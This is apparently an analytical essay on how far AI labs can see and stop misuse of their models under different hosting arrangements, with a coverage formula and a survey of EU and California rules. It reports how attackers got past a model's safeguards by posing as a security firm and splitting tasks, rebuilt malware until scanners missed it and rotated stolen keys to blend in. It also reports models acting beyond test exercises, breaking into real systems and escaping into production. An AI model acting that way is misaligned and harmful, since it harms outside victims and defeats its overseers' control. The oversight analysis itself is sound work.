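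Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check requests for signs of misuse, but not the text. When a customer uses Claude Fable with ZDR, Anthropic's real-time filters still run and it can still act against the account. It can therefore refuse a request for malware and close the account, but it can't read what that account asked for last week.

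The table shows who can do each of the six things. For the open-weight rows, "developer" means the company that trained the model.

| Arrangement | Block a request | Suspend access | Repair or withdraw the model | Find patterns over time | Investigate an incident | Learn how people use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global service | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab, unless the customer has ZDR | Lab, while records last | Lab |
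| Region-pinned service | Lab or cloud company | Lab or cloud company | Lab | Depends on the contract and on who holds the records | Lab or cloud company, perhaps only with the customer's records | Lab, in part |
| Sovereign cloud | Operator, using the lab's filters | Operator; lab, by ending the licence | Lab writes the repair, operator installs it | Operator | Operator | Lab, if the operator reports |
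| Closed model on premises | Customer, using the lab's filters | Customer; lab, by ending the licence | Lab writes the repair, customer installs it | Customer | Customer | Lab, if the customer reports |
| Hosted open weights | Host | Host | Host can drop the model; developer can only publish a new version | Host, if it keeps records | Host and customer | Developer, from public signs only |
| Self-run open weights | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Developer, from public signs only |

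The region-pinned row covers very different contracts. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when a bank buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud company is the data processor. The cloud company also keeps any stored prompts, so Anthropic presumably has to go through it to investigate.

For a closed model on the customer's site, the confidential computing that protects the weights could also preserve some of the lab's power to stop misuse. The lab could make its safety filter part of the approved software, so that its key server would unlock the weights only on machines with the filter. The lab could then block requests without seeing them, but it would not learn that someone had tried 200 versions of a forbidden request unless the machine sent it a count.

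### What monitoring has caught

The labs' misuse reports are the best public evidence that monitoring customers is useful. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal credentials, break into networks and extort at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and emergency services. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* says the company banned the accounts and then developed an automated screening tool.

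A month later Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Fortune (2025) reported that the attackers got past the model's safeguards by posing as a security firm and dividing the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Over ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned the victims. It could hardly have done this without records linking the tasks.

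Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did. In another, a Chinese-speaking group ran agents around the clock to find flaws in network equipment, and a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Monitoring also improves the filters. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse since March 2025 and used what it learned to update its classifiers.

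These reports don't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because it chose the cases and describes them as notable rather than typical. Catching the attackers did not prevent all the harm, since one criminal group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. A banned attacker can also switch to an open-weight model, though nobody has published how many do.

Monitoring can fail even on a lab's own service. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document of the same name, points out an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed. The gap led Anthropic to revise its assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons.

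Labs also study ordinary use, and can do so without staff reading conversations. Anthropic's Clio system, described in December 2024, has a Claude model summarise each conversation without identifying details. It then groups similar summaries and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. Clio helped uncover a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic has since used the same method for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. The September 2025 edition included use through business customers' software and found that in 77% of that use, customers handed tasks over to the model rather than working through them with it. But Clio needs the text of the conversations, so Anthropic can't use it to study work on a customer's own machines.

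The strongest reason for doubt comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody gave them. It says such harm is less likely to come from customers' use than from Anthropic's own, but that harm from customers' use is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but credited this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and little to safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

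METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. If the review is right, losing a lab's monitoring today adds less risk than the misuse reports suggest, at least for models that misbehave unprompted. The added risk will grow as models improve, because their limited capability is what keeps it low now.

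### How much of the work a lab could see

A simple measure of coverage is the share of warning signs that labs can see across all six arrangements:

V = Σ sᵢ × vᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of agent work in arrangement i, and vᵢ is the fraction of warning signs there that the lab can see. Suppose a bank does 70% of its work on a global service where the lab sees 90% of the signs, 20% on a region-pinned service with strict retention terms where the lab sees half, and 10% on its own open-weight model where the lab sees none. Then V is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0, or 73%.

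Nobody has measured v, so the values here are rough judgements: 0.9 for the global service, 0.7 for region-pinned services, 0.3 for sovereign clouds, 0.1 for closed models on premises and zero for both kinds of open weights. A sign counts as seen if the lab's software detects it, even if no employee is allowed to read the text. The 0.7 is an average over customers with ordinary retention, those with ZDR and those on the new monitoring systems that leave the records with the customer.

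The table applies these values to the central forecast for the end of 2028. The last two columns each change one thing.

| Group | Coverage | If v for region-pinned services is 0.4 | If all self-run open-weight work moved to region-pinned services |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | 61% | 44% | 66% |
| EU banks | 53% | 34% | 59% |
| Hospitals | 62% | 43% | 65% |
| EU public bodies | 42% | 28% | 50% |

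At EU banks, a fall in region-pinned visibility from 0.7 to 0.4 would cut coverage by about 18 percentage points, from 52.7% to 34.4%. Moving every self-run open-weight task back to a region-pinned service would add only 6 points. A lab or regulator that wants to preserve oversight of banks should therefore worry more about retention terms than about self-run models. Public bodies are a partial exception, because so much of their work would be in sovereign clouds. If the operators of those clouds passed on enough alerts to raise visibility there from 0.3 to 0.7, coverage for public bodies would rise by about 8 points.

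The formula assumes that an hour of work is equally likely to produce a warning sign wherever it runs. If thieves learn that nobody watches one arrangement, the signs will concentrate there, and the true coverage will be lower than V. The formula also doesn't measure whether the lab can act on what it sees.

### Whether banks and hospitals need watching

One might object that these limits on what labs can see and stop matter little, because banks and hospitals are unlikely attackers. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. An attacker who wants an unmonitored model can also download one today, wherever banks and hospitals run theirs.

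There is now good evidence that attackers steal honest customers' access. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters took a company's AI access key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners'. Anthropic points out that a stolen key can be resold, and that using one makes the victim pay for the computing and makes the attack appear to come from the victim.

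Nearly all the misuse in that report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the 30-day retention rule doesn't cover. If a thief stole an API key from a bank with a zero-data-retention agreement and used it to run Opus, Anthropic would have its classifier results but no text to compare across sessions.

This reply works much better for some arrangements than for others. A key to a global service or a hosted open-weight model works from anywhere on the internet, and the open-weight model's host may have no team that looks for misuse. A key to a model on the bank's own server is useless to a thief who can't reach the bank's network, so moving a model on site removes some of what thieves want. However, a thief already inside the network can still use the bank's agent, with its access to customer files, and nobody outside can notice.

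Misuse by insiders is a weaker reason for the lab to monitor a bank's use of AI. Banks already monitor their staff, and they know better than a lab whether an employee's request is part of the job. An outside monitor would help mainly against the few people who administer the bank's AI system and could alter its logs.

Agents can also misbehave without any attacker. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The same month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment and think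 talk of models "going rogue" shifts responsibility from the people who switched off the safeguards.

The rate of 9 in 43 is weak evidence about a mortgage agent, because the testers had asked for hacking, turned off the cyber safeguards and left internet access on. But such incidents would also be hard to find afterwards at a bank. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

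If logs were kept for only 30 days, the record of the January case would have been deleted long before August. Finding rare failures quickly also requires a great many transcripts. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 tasks. A bank that runs 1,000 tasks a day will see it about once every 100 days and may take it for an isolated fault. A lab that serves 500 such banks will see it five times a day and can fix the model for all of them.

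So the objection is mostly right about deliberate attacks by the organisation itself, and partly right about on-site models, even after allowing for theft. It is weakest for agents that go wrong on their own. If labs can no longer see what a bank's agents do, the main effect is that everyone learns more slowly about failures that many banks share.

### Who else could watch

The customer is the most obvious substitute for the lab. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can contain agents on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. A bank can limit which files an agent opens, require an employee's approval for payments and record every action the agent takes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, which helps a bank that monitors its network. A small hospital may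 have nobody to monitor its network, and no customer can see what the same model does elsewhere.

A company that hosts open-weight models can keep logs, run filters and close accounts. If hosts caught half the warning signs, they would make visible about 5 percentage points of the work at EU banks that labs can't see. But hosts compete with labs for the same privacy-conscious customers, so many will offer to keep no records.

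Safeguards released with the model are weaker. The most thorough account of them is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI, the Chinese lab that develops the GLM models, wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. A developer can publish a guard model that screens prompts and answers, but anyone with the weights can run the model without it. People can often remove trained refusals with a few steps of further training. The framework cites one case in which training on ten unrelated examples undid a method meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

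Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer, because a user can't reactivate something the model never learned. But the model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt.

Honest users can damage these safeguards too. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A bank that trains an open-weight model on its own loan files could weaken its refusals without noticing, so it should repeat its safety tests after every round of training. If the bank trained a model through a closed service, the lab would have a chance of catching the change.

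According to the framework, developers can't monitor a model after releasing its weights. Its suggested substitutes are indirect and, by its own account, incomplete: abuse of similar closed models, checks on modified copies that people publish, and shared incident warnings. Using abuse of closed models as a signal makes open-weight safety partly dependent on the closed labs' monitoring, so if OpenAI or Anthropic agreed to retain less customer data, open-weight developers would also know less about misuse.

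Because so little works after release, the framework puts most of the effort before release. Under the framework, developers should judge a model by the worst that a well-resourced group could make it do after retraining, and set stricter limits than they would for a closed model. They should release models in the middle risk zone in stages. In August 2026, Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, giving it to vetted security partners first, then offering it as a service, and publishing the weights last. Staging gives defenders some time but no lasting control. The framework is voluntary, and Z.AI has an interest in continuing to release weights.

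The framework also leaves out the risk of losing control of a model, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this worse. That omission is hard to accept for agents. The framework warns that flaws in a popular open-weight model spread to everything built on it, and that repairs work only if users install them. Both points apply to an agent that exceeds its instructions.

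### What the law asks of labs

Neither of the two main sets of rules for frontier labs requires a lab to be able to see what its customers do with its models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how labs can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", in effect the most capable ones, and labs that sign it promise to monitor those models after release. The chapter suggests privacy-preserving analysis of prompts and answers, but also methods that need no logs, such as collecting user reports, rewarding people who find flaws, and watching public forums and known malware.

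Open-weight developers whose models pose systemic risk must also test and secure them, and track and report serious incidents, according to Tse and colleagues' summary of the rules. A bank that modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the threshold is about a third of the computing used to train the original, far more than a bank would use to adapt a model to loan files.

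Under the code, once a lab learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days to report some other harms. If a hospital's on-site agent causes harm and the hospital tells nobody, the lab has nothing to report. The code tries to reduce this problem by asking labs to make it easy for users and downstream companies to report incidents, but it can't make customers report them.

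California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works in a similar way. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The definition is narrow and covers, for instance, a loss of control that causes injury or death, or a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that leaked a bank's loan files would not normally count. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but the law does not similarly require them to monitor what customers do.

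These rules give labs little legal reason to refuse an on-premises contract. They also create a mildly perverse incentive for labs to see less, since they then have less to report. A lab that ships weights can counter this by requiring the customer to keep logs and report incidents.

EU law will eventually impose similar requirements on customers directly. The AI Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Once those rules apply, organisations that use such systems must monitor them, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. The six-month minimum is much longer than Anthropic's 30 days, and it applies wherever the model runs.
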